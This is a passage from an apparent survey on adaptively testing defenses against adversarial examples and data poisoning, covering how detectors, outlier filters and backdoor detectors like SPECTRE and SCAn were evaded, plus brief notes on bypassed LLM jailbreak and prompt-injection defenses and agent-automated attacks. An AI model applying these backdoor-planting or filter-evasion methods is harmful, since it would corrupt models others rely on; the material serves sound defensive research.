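Complicated defenses often depend on one or two components, and attacking only those is simpler and stronger than attacking the whole defense. Removing the components one at a time shows which ones provide the protection. A filter that combines six signals, like the one Li and colleagues built, might get most of its detection from two of them, and an attacker would then need to disguise only those two.

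**An attack's objective should track success.** Tramèr and colleagues chose one defense partly because its designers seemed to have done everything right. It had a separate detector for each class, and only the detector for the predicted class checked the input. The designers' adaptive attack tried to raise the scores of wrong-class detectors in general, so it could spend effort on a detector that would never check the image. For each wrong class, Tramèr and colleagues made the classifier predict that class and then attacked only its detector. At a 5% FPR, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

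In poisoning, the attacker's objective is a high attack success rate (ASR) after filtering and retraining. How closely the poisoned samples' internal features resemble those of clean samples is an unreliable substitute for this objective, because hiding the poison this way can also weaken it.

A defense should be tested against an attack built for it, because for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore treat tests against older attacks as a sanity check, even if those attacks were adaptive attacks on other defenses. They suggest putting non-adaptive results in an appendix.

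Tramèr and colleagues defeated a detector called *The Odds are Odd*, which adds random noise to an image and checks how much the class scores change. Standard attacks produce images that stand out because they are either very close to the boundary between two classes or classified with unusual confidence. The new attack instead makes each adversarial image's class scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector's designers had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. The simplest form of the new attack cut the detection rate to 17%, and a version that also accounted for the noise cut it to zero.

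Simple attacks also made failures easier to diagnose. The designers of another detector had attacked it by optimizing four quantities at once, which is hard because one quantity can easily dominate the rest. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial image that the classifier was very confident about, then moved it back toward the original until it passed both of the detector's checks. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced accuracy to zero, and the detector flagged none of the images.

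Even when testers choose a sensible attack, they can fail to make it work. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, examined a defense that plants a backdoor in the defender's own network, so that an attacker's search drifts toward it and becomes easy to spot. The designers reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean input, so 0.5 is chance.) Carlini reduced it to 0.02 in two and a half hours. His first attempt brought the AUC to 0.46 using the same formula as the designers' own adaptive test, and he couldn't explain why theirs had failed. The designers then changed the defense, and Carlini did not test the new version.

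The same thing has happened with defenses for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that bypassed 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks had a success rate above 90% against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero.

### How poisoning differs

This record is a good reason to distrust a poison filter that has been tested only against static attacks, or against only one adaptive attack by its own designers. But it doesn't show that every poison filter will fail, because poisoning is a different problem for both the attacker and the tester.

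| | Adversarial examples | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trying one change | One pass through a finished model | Possibly a full retraining |
| Detector during the attack | Fixed | Refitted on data that includes the poison |
| Attempts on the real system | Often many | Often one |
| What has to get past the detector | Each altered input | Enough samples to affect training |

The cost of retraining makes poison filters harder to test. In the notation used earlier, an attacker with a poison budget $\epsilon$ wants to solve

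$$\max_{|D_p| \le \epsilon |D_c|} \text{ASR}\big(\text{Train}(D_{san})\big).$$

Every change to the poison $D_p$ can change the fitted detector, the samples it removes and the model trained on the rest. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps in their attacks. If every step required training a new model and training took an hour, 1,000 steps would take about six weeks on one machine.

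Testers therefore rely on shortcuts, such as a smaller model, an approximation of how training would respond, or poison designed by hand around the detector's main assumption. An attack may then fail because of the shortcut rather than because the detector is strong. Obfuscated gradients cause a similar problem. Removing a sample is a yes-or-no step with no useful gradient, much like the jumps in thermometer encoding, so a filter may look strong because the tester's method can't optimize through it. One possible remedy is to replace removal with a smooth weight on each sample while designing the poison, then run the real filter for the final test.

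A filter is not better because attacks on it take a lot of time and compute to test. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. The same applies to an attack that takes a week of retraining, if the attacker has the time and compute. Attackers can also practice on a model that takes less compute to train than the real one. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a similar number of poisoned documents worked on models of very different sizes, which suggests that a small model may be a useful stand-in when the backdoor is simple.

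Refitting the detector on data that includes the poison can help or hurt the attacker. It gives the attacker some influence over the detector, which someone attacking a finished model never has. But poison that passes the current detector may fail once the detector has been refitted on it, so a tester who never refits can overestimate the attack.

The defender has an advantage when the attacker gets only one attempt. One defense that Tramèr and colleagues studied was so random that it misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images on any given try, so an attacker could submit the same image until the defense misclassified it. Someone who poisons a dataset usually can't retry like this, because the defender trains the model once and the attacker may see the result only months later, if at all.

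Randomness should be more useful against poisoning than against adversarial examples. The defender can choose the random seed after collecting the data, so the attacker has to prepare poison that works on average over the possible seeds. Carlini and Wagner found that randomization was the most effective of the ten defenses they studied because it made an attacker with full access to the model do nearly as much work as one who couldn't see it. A poisoner already can't see the model, because it hasn't been trained yet.

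Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks designed on one model and used on another need the two to be very similar, and that even the best typically succeed less than half the time. This helps the defender, but it also means a test using a single stand-in model can't support a claim of near-perfect protection. The tester should try several stand-ins, including one as close as possible to the real model.

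The advantage also shrinks when the attacker gets feedback. If an organization retrains its spam filter every week, an attacker can try again each time and check which messages get through. A company that trains one model a year on a fixed dataset gives an attacker much less feedback.

The difference in the last row of the table helps an attacker who poisons data. A detector that catches 98% of adversarial examples stops 98% of the attempts if the attacker doesn't adapt. A poison filter with the same TPR may not stop the attack at all because, as explained earlier, a little surviving poison can be enough. A backdoor also works every time the trigger appears, while a successful adversarial example causes one mistake.

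Some of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs still apply, with small changes. An attacker allowed 500 poisoned samples can submit only 100, so the best attack with a larger budget is at least as strong as the best with a smaller one. If measured success falls as the budget grows, perhaps because the extra poison is easier to spot, the tester should report the best result at or below each budget. An adaptive attack that does worse than the static one needs more work. If even a huge budget produces no successful attack, the tester should suspect a mistake in the attack before crediting the filter.

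### Can adaptive testing be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that people must design them by hand for each defense. As evidence, they pointed to AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time. Its developers had run it on four of the same defenses, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also couldn't be applied directly to detectors.

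AutoAttack runs a fixed set of attacks, whereas an AI agent can read a defense's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents do this. The agents broke 87% of defenses whose code had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of defenses in the original research code. These figures combine the successes of several agents. The best single result reported for the research code was 30%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (2025).

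Messy software seems to explain much of the gap. In the preprint of the same paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) traced where an earlier agent got stuck on 51 implementations of published defenses. A defense counted as broken if the attack cut its accuracy to less than half its normal level. The agent ran 31 of the defenses in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, and broke 11. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

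Better programming would fix many of these failures, and the models in the study are now well behind the best available. Other failures were closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. For example, the agent sometimes obtained a gradient that did not help the attack and never found a way to fix it.

Newer results weaken the 2020 claim further. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining parts of them. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an inexpensive automated test for defenses against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data an AI agent reads. The test made the attack succeed again against four of five defenses that had withstood static attacks.

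Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed set of attacks is enough to test a defense, but people no longer have to tailor every attack themselves. Automated attacks are most useful for exposing weak defenses with little effort. A failed attack may only mean that the attacking agent wasn't good enough, so a person should still examine any defense that survives.

Poisoning is harder to automate because an agent may have to train a model to find out whether an idea worked. The evidence for automated poisoning is also more limited, but *AutoBackdoor* (2025) used language-model agents to design triggers and write and refine the poisoned data without human help. Existing defenses struggled to detect the resulting attacks or limit the damage.

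## Attack experiments on outlier filters for linear classifiers

Linear classifiers make adaptive tests of a poison filter practical because they train quickly and the usual training loss has only one best-fitting model, so the random seed hardly matters. Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to test five common filters against an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure.

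A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. In a spam filter, the features might be word counts, and a message with a total above zero counts as spam. The symbol $\theta$ denotes the list of weights. The main results are for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which learns its weights by penalizing every training sample that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

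### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants the highest possible error on the test set after the defender has filtered the data and trained on the rest. In the notation used earlier, the problem is

$$\max_{D_p} \; L_{0\text{-}1}(\hat\theta; D_{test}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |D_p| = \epsilon |D_c|, \quad D_p \subseteq F_\beta, \quad \beta = B(D_c \cup D_p).$$

$L_{0\text{-}1}$ is the share of test samples that the model gets wrong, and $\epsilon$ is at most 3%. $F_\beta$ is the feasible set, meaning every valid input whose suspicion score is below the threshold for its class. The defender keeps the samples in this set, $D_{san} = D \cap F_\beta$, and trains on them:

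$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{|D_{san}|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_{san}} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss on one sample, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights.

The condition $D_p \subseteq F_\beta$ makes the attack adaptive. Every change to the poison also changes $\beta$ and $\hat\theta$, so nobody can solve this problem exactly at a realistic size. Koh and colleagues therefore developed three approximate attacks, one of which was too slow for large datasets and sometimes got stuck on a mediocre solution. Because the attacks are approximate, the measured damage is a lower limit on the damage an ideal attacker could do.

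### Five filters and one set of poison

Koh and colleagues chose the filters to cover the main existing approaches to outlier removal.

| Filter | What the defender fits to the mixed data | Suspicion score of a sample |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | The average of each class, $\beta_y$ | $\lVert x - \beta_y \rVert_2$ |
| Slab | The average of each class | $\lvert (\beta_1 - \beta_{-1})^\top (x - \beta_y) \rvert$ |
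| Loss | A model trained on all the data | The model's loss on the sample |
| SVD | The main directions of the data, $\beta$ | $\lVert (I - \beta\beta^\top)x \rVert_2$ |
| k-NN | The whole dataset | Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbor |

For a linear model, the loss filter resembles the slab filter, except that it learns the relevant direction from the data instead of using the line between the class averages. The SVD (singular value decomposition) filter is the low-rank projection described earlier. It keeps the fewest directions that account for at least 95% of the data's total squared size.

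Each filter removes the most suspicious 5% of each class. The poison is 2.9% of the mixed data (3 parts in 103), so a filter that ranked samples perfectly could remove all of it if the attacker split it evenly between the classes. If the attacker put it all into one of two equal classes, it would be 5.7% of that class, and the same filter would remove 88% of it. The 5% limit is therefore high enough to remove most of the poison, so if most of it survives, the filter has ranked it as less suspicious than the clean samples it removed.

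Koh and colleagues ran each of the five filters separately on the same poisoned data. Attacking every filter with one set of poison is harder than designing new poison for each, and it's a sensible way to represent an attacker who knows the common filters but not which one the defender picked. The fair score for such an attack is its result against the filter that defends best.

The experiments run the filters separately, but a real defender could use all five at once. If every poisoned sample passes each filter, and the defender fits all five to the same data, the combination won't catch any of the poison either, and it could delete up to a quarter of the training data. Combining filters would help if each one caught a different part of the poison, so a tester should check how much the samples removed by each filter overlap.

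### Poisoned samples that make each other look normal

The filters failed for two different reasons, depending on how easily a few samples could change what the filter treated as normal.

As described earlier, half a dozen poisoned samples placed side by side can get past the k-NN filter. Grouping samples also works on the SVD filter, though less directly. Suppose an unusual email points in a direction in which the clean data hardly extends. One copy adds little to the data's total size in that direction, but 60 copies add 60 times as much. If that is enough for the filter to include the direction among the main ones, all 60 copies score as normal.

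The loss filter has a similar weakness. Fitting one odd sample barely lowers the average loss, so the trained model usually fits it poorly and its loss stays high. Training is more likely to fit a clump of similar samples, because one adjustment reduces the loss on all of them. Two of the attacks that Koh and colleagues developed exploit this. They start with "decoy" weights, which make many mistakes on the test data but have low loss on the training data, and then look for poison that a model with those weights would fit well. A defender who trains on the poisoned data and searches for badly fitted samples is therefore unlikely to find the poison.

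### Stable filters leave room for harmful samples

Clumping doesn't help much against the L2 and slab filters. Both depend on class averages, which barely move when so little of the data is poison, so the attacker has to treat the filter's boundary as roughly fixed and look for the most harmful samples inside it.

An L2 filter can leave a lot of room inside its cutoff for poisoned samples. In a class with 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean sample is about 10 units from the class average, because small deviations in 100 features add up. A filter that removes the most distant 5% would have a cutoff of about 11. A poisoned sample could therefore be almost 11 standard deviations from the average on one feature and still pass, provided it is average on the rest. No clean sample would come close to that on any one feature, but the filter measures only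 total distance. With 10,000 features, the cutoff would be about 101.

The slab filter would catch this sample if the extreme feature lay along the line between the class averages, but it doesn't measure distance at right angles to that line. The L2 filter limits distance in those directions, but only loosely. A poisoned sample can pass both filters by staying near its class average along the line and moving far from it in other directions, up to the L2 limit.

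When an SVM fits such a sample badly, the sample shifts the weights in proportion to its feature values, so a value of 11 shifts a weight much more than a typical value of 1. With enough of these samples in the training data, the SVM may give a large weight to a feature that barely helps predict the class, and misclassify clean inputs on which that feature is high or low.

### Two distinct samples are enough

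Koh and colleagues proved that clumping the poison need not limit an attacker against a two-class SVM or logistic regression (a similar linear classifier with a smoother loss). Any model that an attacker can produce with many different poisoned samples can also be produced with at most two distinct ones, one per class, repeated as needed.

The reason is easiest to see for an SVM. Each sample that is misclassified or inside the margin contributes to the loss gradient in proportion to its features, so ten such samples from one class contribute exactly as much as ten copies of their average. Samples correctly classified outside the margin contribute nothing, so the attacker can drop them.

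One of the theorem's two main conditions is that the feasible set for each class must be convex, so a point midway between two allowed points is also allowed. Otherwise the filter might accept ten samples individually but reject their average. The sets left by the L2, slab, SVD and loss filters are convex for a linear SVM. The set left by a k-NN filter generally isn't, although an attacker can easily fool that filter anyway by clumping poisoned points together. Word counts also break the condition, because the average of two emails may contain half a word. Koh and colleagues therefore rounded fractional counts up or down at random.

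The other condition is that the feasible set stays fixed. In practice the defender refits the filter on the poisoned data, so replacing 100 samples with copies of two could change which samples pass. This change is small for the L2 and slab filters. For filters that are sensitive to a few samples, it usually helps the attacker.

A defender could check for duplicates, which none of the five filters does explicitly. That would stop an attacker who submitted exact copies, but not one who varied the copies slightly. A defender could instead look for unusually dense clumps, but an attacker who knew about the search could spread the poison out. The theorem shows that an attacker can use just two distinct samples without losing effectiveness, but it doesn't require the attacker to do so.

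### The damage on different datasets

The largest increase in test error was on the Enron dataset, where the task is to separate spam from ordinary email. Without poison, the SVM misclassified 3% of the test messages. With 3% poison and the filters in place, it misclassified 24%. The training set has 4,137 emails, so 3% poison is about 124 added emails.

About 750 poisoned reviews raised the error from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of 25,000 movie reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative. Random guessing would give 50% error.

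The attacks did much less damage on two image tasks, MNIST-1-7 (telling handwritten ones from sevens) and Dogfish (telling photos of dogs from photos of fish). Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had already proved limits on the possible damage for such tasks in 2017. A tester who used only these two datasets might have concluded that outlier filters work well, even though results from Enron alone might have suggested that they are close to useless.

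Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, studied why linear models on some datasets resist the best known attacks without any defense. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, they described the best possible attack mathematically and proved that it does little harm when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the region in which the attacker may place poison is small. They found that these properties largely explain the differences between the standard benchmark datasets.

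This fits with how an SVM learns. The poison's pull on the weights is at most its share of the data times the length of the longest feature vector the attacker may use, so shrinking the permitted region lowers this maximum. If the classes are compact and far apart, the boundary can also move some distance before it crosses many clean samples. In image data, pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits the region even without a filter. An email can repeat a word hundreds of times, so most of the limit on email data has to come from the filter.

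A filter's good result on a well-separated dataset may therefore have little to do with the filter. Running the strongest available attack with the filter switched off tests this. If the error barely rises, the dataset can't show whether the filter works.

### Weak attacks mislead in both directions

The same filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. A defender using the same data and the same 5% removal rule would therefore have judged the filters excellent or poor depending on which attack was used to test them.

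The failure of the older attacks also shows that attack research can exaggerate the threat. An attack that ruins an unprotected model may pose little danger to anyone who deletes outliers. Koh and colleagues argue that defenses need to account for attacks aimed at them and that attacks need to account for defenses. A paper that proposes a new poisoning attack should at least test it against a few filters that are easy to run, and then test it again after adapting it to those filters.

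Neither result on its own shows how much a filter helps. To measure that, a tester needs to compare the error under the best attack on an unfiltered model with the error under the best attack on a filtered one. For example, if an attacker could push error to 40% without a filter but only 24% with it, the filter would be useful even though it had "failed" an adaptive test. Each measurement needs its own set of poisoned samples, because an attacker who doesn't have to evade a filter would choose different ones.

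Koh and colleagues counted only the damage from poison that got into the training set. Poison meant to make the filter discard good data would need a separate test.

### When the attacker knows less

The main experiments let the attacker see the test set, but Koh and colleagues repeated the attack without that access and still got strong results. This makes sense for an attack on overall accuracy, because the training and test data come from the same source, so the attacker can use clean training samples to estimate which errors the model will make.

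The attacker may also not know how strongly the defender regularizes the model. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization can hurt the defender, even though it limits how far any one sample can move the weights. They explain that a heavily regularized model is less able to fit the small number of poisoned samples.

Failing to fit the poison is bad for the defender because the model then compromises between the poison and the clean data, which moves the decision boundary for all messages. Enron has 5,166 features and only 4,137 training emails, so a flexible model can often fit the poisoned samples by adjusting weights that hardly affect ordinary messages. A heavy penalty on large weights rules out many of these adjustments and forces the compromise. A tester should therefore try several regularization strengths and adapt the attack to each, because a single setting could make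 the defense look better or worse than it is.

These tests make the result more realistic, but the attacker still knows a great deal, including the clean training set. An attacker who had to collect similar emails independently might do worse, and how much worse would depend on how closely those emails matched the defender's.

### How far the results extend

The experiments used small datasets and simple models, so their poisoning budget should be applied to larger ones with care. A linear model minimizes its average loss, so doubling the clean data without adding poison roughly halves the poison's influence. An attacker who wants to raise overall error therefore has to add poison in proportion to the size of the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models with a near-constant number of documents. Enron's 3% was 124 emails, but 3% of 10 million emails would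 be 300,000. The filters' failure on Enron doesn't mean that a few hundred messages could do as much damage at a large email provider.

The basic finding extends to regression models, which predict a number such as a price instead of choosing a class. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) found that existing defenses failed to stop its attacks on either linear models or deep networks.

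Koh and colleagues treated each filter as a constraint that the poison must satisfy, whereas the regression attacks include detectability in the attacker's objective. The attacker can then choose how much damage to give up to make the poison harder to detect. This lets one attack evade several kinds of defense without targeting a specific weakness in any of them. If such attacks work, keeping the choice of filter secret protects the defender less than one might hope.

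A tester can also use this approach to plot damage against detectability, which is more informative than a single result at a 5% removal rate. The same paper proposes a new defense, BayesClean, which accounts for the model's uncertainty and works better against the stealthy attacks than earlier defenses do. The next test should be an attack designed around that use of uncertainty.

For deep image classifiers, an outlier filter can fail even when the attacker hasn't tried to fool it. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes a targeted attack that slightly alters correctly labeled training images, choosing the changes for their effect on training. In a test on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 2,000 images, or 4%. A filter that removed 500 images caught 248 of the poisoned ones on average, compared with 200 for random removal. When it removed 1,000, it caught 467, compared with 400.

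These counts imply that all the poison was in one class and made up 40% of it. With that much poison, a filter fitted to the mixed data would have trouble identifying which group was normal. The test therefore shows that outlier removal can fail badly on a deep network, but not how well the same filter would work if the poison were a much smaller share of the class.

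## Attack experiments on detectors that use a network's internal features

Many detectors that examine a network's internal features rely on the poisoned and clean samples of the target class forming two separate groups, as described earlier. Qi and colleagues call this the latent separability assumption.

Suppose an attacker puts a patch on pictures of dogs and labels them "truck". The dogs have nothing but the label in common with trucks, so the easiest way for the network to fit the labels is to learn a separate rule that the patch means "truck". The patch must also produce a signal strong enough to outweigh everything in the picture that indicates a dog. Real trucks never produce that signal, so the network's internal features should differ between the patched dogs and the real trucks.

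Tang and colleagues found that a trigger can override the rest of an image's content. They put a trigger on 200 images from a single class of GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. These images made up about 0.5% of the training data. The trained network then assigned the attacker's label to more than half of all test images with the trigger, whatever their class. When they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, the rate was 98.7%.

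### How four detectors use the separation

All four detectors take each training sample's features, usually from the last layer before the output, and examine one class at a time.

**Spectral Signatures** finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most. If $h_i$ is the feature vector of sample $i$, $\bar h$ is the class average and $v$ is that direction, the suspicion score is

$$s_i = \big(v^\top (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2.$$

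A group of poisoned samples far from the clean ones increases the class's spread in that direction, so $v$ points roughly toward the poisoned samples and they get the highest scores. This works only if the averages of the two groups are far enough apart.

**Activation Clustering** compresses the features to 10–15 numbers and splits each class into two clusters. It produces two clusters even when there is no poison, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether to delete one. Qi and colleagues deleted any cluster that held less than 35% of its class.

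**SCAn**, Tang and colleagues' detector, compares classes. It treats each feature vector as a sum, $r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$, where $\mu_t$ is the identity of class $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is variation such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same pattern in every class and estimates the pattern from a small clean dataset. It then tests whether one identity or two fit each class better. If two identities fit a class much better than they fit other classes, that class probably contains poison.

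**SPECTRE** refines Spectral Signatures. It estimates the normal spread of the features with statistics that a few bad samples can't easily distort, and rescales the features so that ordinary variation no longer hides the poison. It then removes samples only from the class that looks most suspicious.

### An attacker who controls training

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, showed that a network can have a working backdoor without the separation. Their attacker trains the network and adds a second one, called a discriminator, that tries to tell poisoned samples from clean ones by their features. The attacker trains the main network to minimize

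$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), y\big) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_D\big(D(h), b\big).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the discriminator's loss in predicting from the features $h$ whether a sample is poisoned ($b = 1$) or clean ($b = 0$). Because of the minus sign, the main network's loss falls when the discriminator's loss rises, so training makes the features of poisoned and clean samples more similar.

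In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the training set had 2,241 poisoned images. With an ordinary network, Spectral Signatures missed 54 of them, and the backdoor worked 1.5% of the time after retraining. With the attacker's network, Spectral Signatures missed 1,050, and the backdoor worked 97.3% of the time. Activation Clustering also failed, and the backdoor worked 96.2% of the time, even though Tan and Shokri assumed that the defender would always delete the more heavily poisoned cluster.

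These results are weak evidence about an attacker who can only supply data. The poisoned images were ordinary ones with a white square in the corner, and both filters caught nearly all of them when the features came from a normally trained network. A defender who trained a fresh network to compute the features would have been safe from this attack.

Tang and colleagues came closer with an attack that needed no control over training. Its trigger works only on images from one chosen class. The attacker also adds "cover" images from other classes, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network's output then has to depend on the trigger and the rest of the image together. On GTSRB, Activation Clustering had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. Against an ordinary backdoor, it could catch the same share without flagging any clean classes.

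SCAn still detected this attack. Qi and colleagues later found that much of the separation remained when they trained with standard random flips and crops, and in their tests on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE removed all of the poison. It was still unknown whether poisoned data alone could defeat all these detectors.

### An attacker who only supplies data

Qi and colleagues responded with two attacks. Adaptive-Blend's trigger is a faint image laid over the whole picture, while Adaptive-Patch uses small patches. Both attacks use two methods to change what the network learns most easily.

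The first uses the helper images described earlier, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Because of these images, the network can't fit the data by learning that the trigger always means the target class. It has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, so a poisoned image's features depend on both and look more like those of ordinary images.

Helpers also weaken the backdoor, because the network learns from them that the trigger often means nothing. The attacker compensates by using weaker, varied versions of the trigger in the training data and the full trigger at test time. The full trigger is strong enough to activate the backdoor despite the helpers, and the variety keeps the poisoned samples from forming a tight cluster.

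The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a small image network, with 150 payload images per attack. The results are averages over three runs. For comparison, the researchers ran six older attacks with the same payload.

| Detector | TPR, six older attacks | TPR, Adaptive-Blend | TPR, Adaptive-Patch | ASR after filtering, Adaptive-Blend | ASR after filtering, Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
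| No filter | – | – | – | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9% | 0% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE's row is the most important. SPECTRE had removed almost all of the poison in each of the six older attacks while deleting only 0.2% of the clean data, so someone who tested it only on those attacks would have concluded that the problem was solved.

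The test favored the defender in two ways. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE were given the number of payload images, which a real defender would have to guess, and removed 1.5 times that number (225 images) from each class or from the chosen class. The researchers also trained each network with and without random image changes and reported whichever result was better for the detector.

Counting helper images, Adaptive-Blend altered 300 images and Adaptive-Patch altered 450, but the TPR covers only the 150 payload images. To make the poison budgets more comparable, Qi and colleagues reran the older attacks with 300 altered images each, and SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the payload in every case. This is a fair comparison for Adaptive-Blend, but none of the older attacks was run with 450 altered images to match Adaptive-Patch.

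Another control tested whether Adaptive-Patch succeeded only because its patches differed from those in older attacks. When the attack used the same patches without helpers, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison, so the patches alone don't explain the attack's success.

### SCAn had passed its designers' adaptive tests

Tang and colleagues had tried to break SCAn themselves. They first tested whether an attacker could train a substitute network to estimate the variation pattern that SCAn relies on. They trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The differences between the estimated patterns were about as large as the patterns themselves, so an estimate from a substitute would be nearly useless.

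They then ran an automated search. In each round, the program poisoned the dataset, trained a network, ran SCAn and adjusted the trigger to lower SCAn's score for the target class. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on a machine with two GPUs, the score had not fallen meaningfully.

Yet SCAn removed none of the payload in either of Qi and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported in *TED-LaST* that SCAn also caught none of the triggered CIFAR-10 images from either attack when they used it to screen inputs to a trained model. On GTSRB, it caught almost none from Adaptive-Blend but a sizable share from Adaptive-Patch.

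The month-long search failed because it changed only the trigger's appearance, while the successful attacks changed which images carried the trigger and how those images were labeled. These attacks didn't need to know SCAn's fitted parameters because they exploited the assumption behind the detector. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even with a large compute budget, if it can't change the parts of the attack that could defeat the detector.

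### Choosing the amount of poison

Qi and colleagues tested whether the ordinary blended-image attack could evade a clustering detector by using less poison. They cut the number of poisoned images from 150 to 50, but SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 69.7% to 8.7%. A tester who only lowered the poison rate would have concluded that SPECTRE was robust.

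The number of helpers also matters. The next table shows Adaptive-Blend with a fixed payload of 150 images.

| Helper images | ASR without a filter | SPECTRE's TPR | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

The backdoor is strongest without helpers if there is no filter, but nearly useless once SPECTRE has run. At 450 helpers, the filter finds nothing, but the backdoor is weaker. The attacker does best in between, at about 200. (The ASR is slightly higher after filtering in the last two rows, presumably because results vary between training runs.)

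Helpers are not enough without the weakened, varied triggers. When Qi and colleagues used helpers without these triggers, the backdoor worked only 52.1% of the time even with no filter, and 32.5% of the time after SPECTRE. An early version of an adaptive attack can therefore make a detector look fairly good, and the tester may need to fix a side effect of the evasion before the attack becomes strong.

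The attacks also work best with an intermediate number of payload images. With 50 payload images and 50 helpers, SPECTRE removed only 2.0% of the poison, but the backdoor worked just 18.1% of the time even without a filter. At 1,000 payload images, the attacks became much easier to detect because so many samples carried the trigger that the network learned a strong signal for it despite the helpers. A sound test therefore covers a range of budgets, since testing only 50 images would make the attack seem weak and testing only 1,000 would make the detector seem effective.

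### Other datasets and networks

A detector that fails against an adaptive attack may also fail against non-adaptive ones. On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed 0% of the poison from both adaptive attacks, but also 0% from three of the four older attacks in the same test. This may be because SPECTRE searches only one class and misses all the poison if it picks the wrong one. Its failure against the adaptive attacks on GTSRB is therefore informative only when compared with its result on the one older attack it stopped.

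Detection also depends on the network's architecture. On the same dataset, Spectral Signatures removed 13.3% of Adaptive-Blend's poisoned samples with ResNet-20 but 59.3% with VGG-16, another image network. The detector uses only the features that the chosen network learns, so results from one architecture can't establish how well it works.

The attacks did not defeat every kind of defense. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model and then trains the model to ignore it. This cut Adaptive-Patch's attack success rate to 2.2%, although Adaptive-Blend still worked 72.4% of the time.

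Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which samples were poisoned to find the flat boundary that best separated the features of poisoned and clean samples. The two groups still differed, though much less than in older attacks. A defender doesn't know which samples are poisoned and so can't draw this boundary, but a better detector might find the remaining difference.

### Changing training to expose the poison

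All four detectors let the network learn the backdoor normally and then inspect the result. A defender can instead change the training to make poisoned samples stand out. Qi and colleagues list this approach among those that don't depend on latent separation. Confusion training (2023), developed by several of the same researchers, adds clean samples with random labels to the suspect data. The random labels stop the network from learning ordinary features, but it can still learn to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. Samples to which the network still assigns their given labels are therefore suspicious.

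An adaptive test of this method should target that difference. Helper images make the backdoor depend on the rest of the picture, so a tester could use them to look for a backdoor that relies so heavily on ordinary features that random labels disrupt it too.

### Following an input through the layers

Mo and colleagues instead looked at every layer of the network. Their detector, TED-LaST, screens inputs to a trained model rather than training data, and it needs 200 clean samples per class. But they developed it in direct response to Qi and colleagues' attacks.

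When a model classifies a picture as a truck, TED-LaST ranks the clean samples at each layer by how close their features are to the picture's and records the rank of the nearest truck. A picture of a real truck usually has another truck close by at every layer. A picture of a dog with the trigger may start out close to other dogs and move toward the trucks only in later layers. An earlier version, TED, looked for unusual sequences of ranks across all classes together. TED-LaST compares each input only with its predicted class and gives more weight to the layers that separate that class best.

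The researchers tested it on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images, with the FPR set to 5%. The precision and F1 scores they report for CIFAR-10 imply a TPR of about 93% against Adaptive-Blend and 91% against Adaptive-Patch. The precision of 94% or more depends on half the test images being triggered. If one input in 1,000 carried a trigger, fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs would be triggered at the same TPR and FPR.

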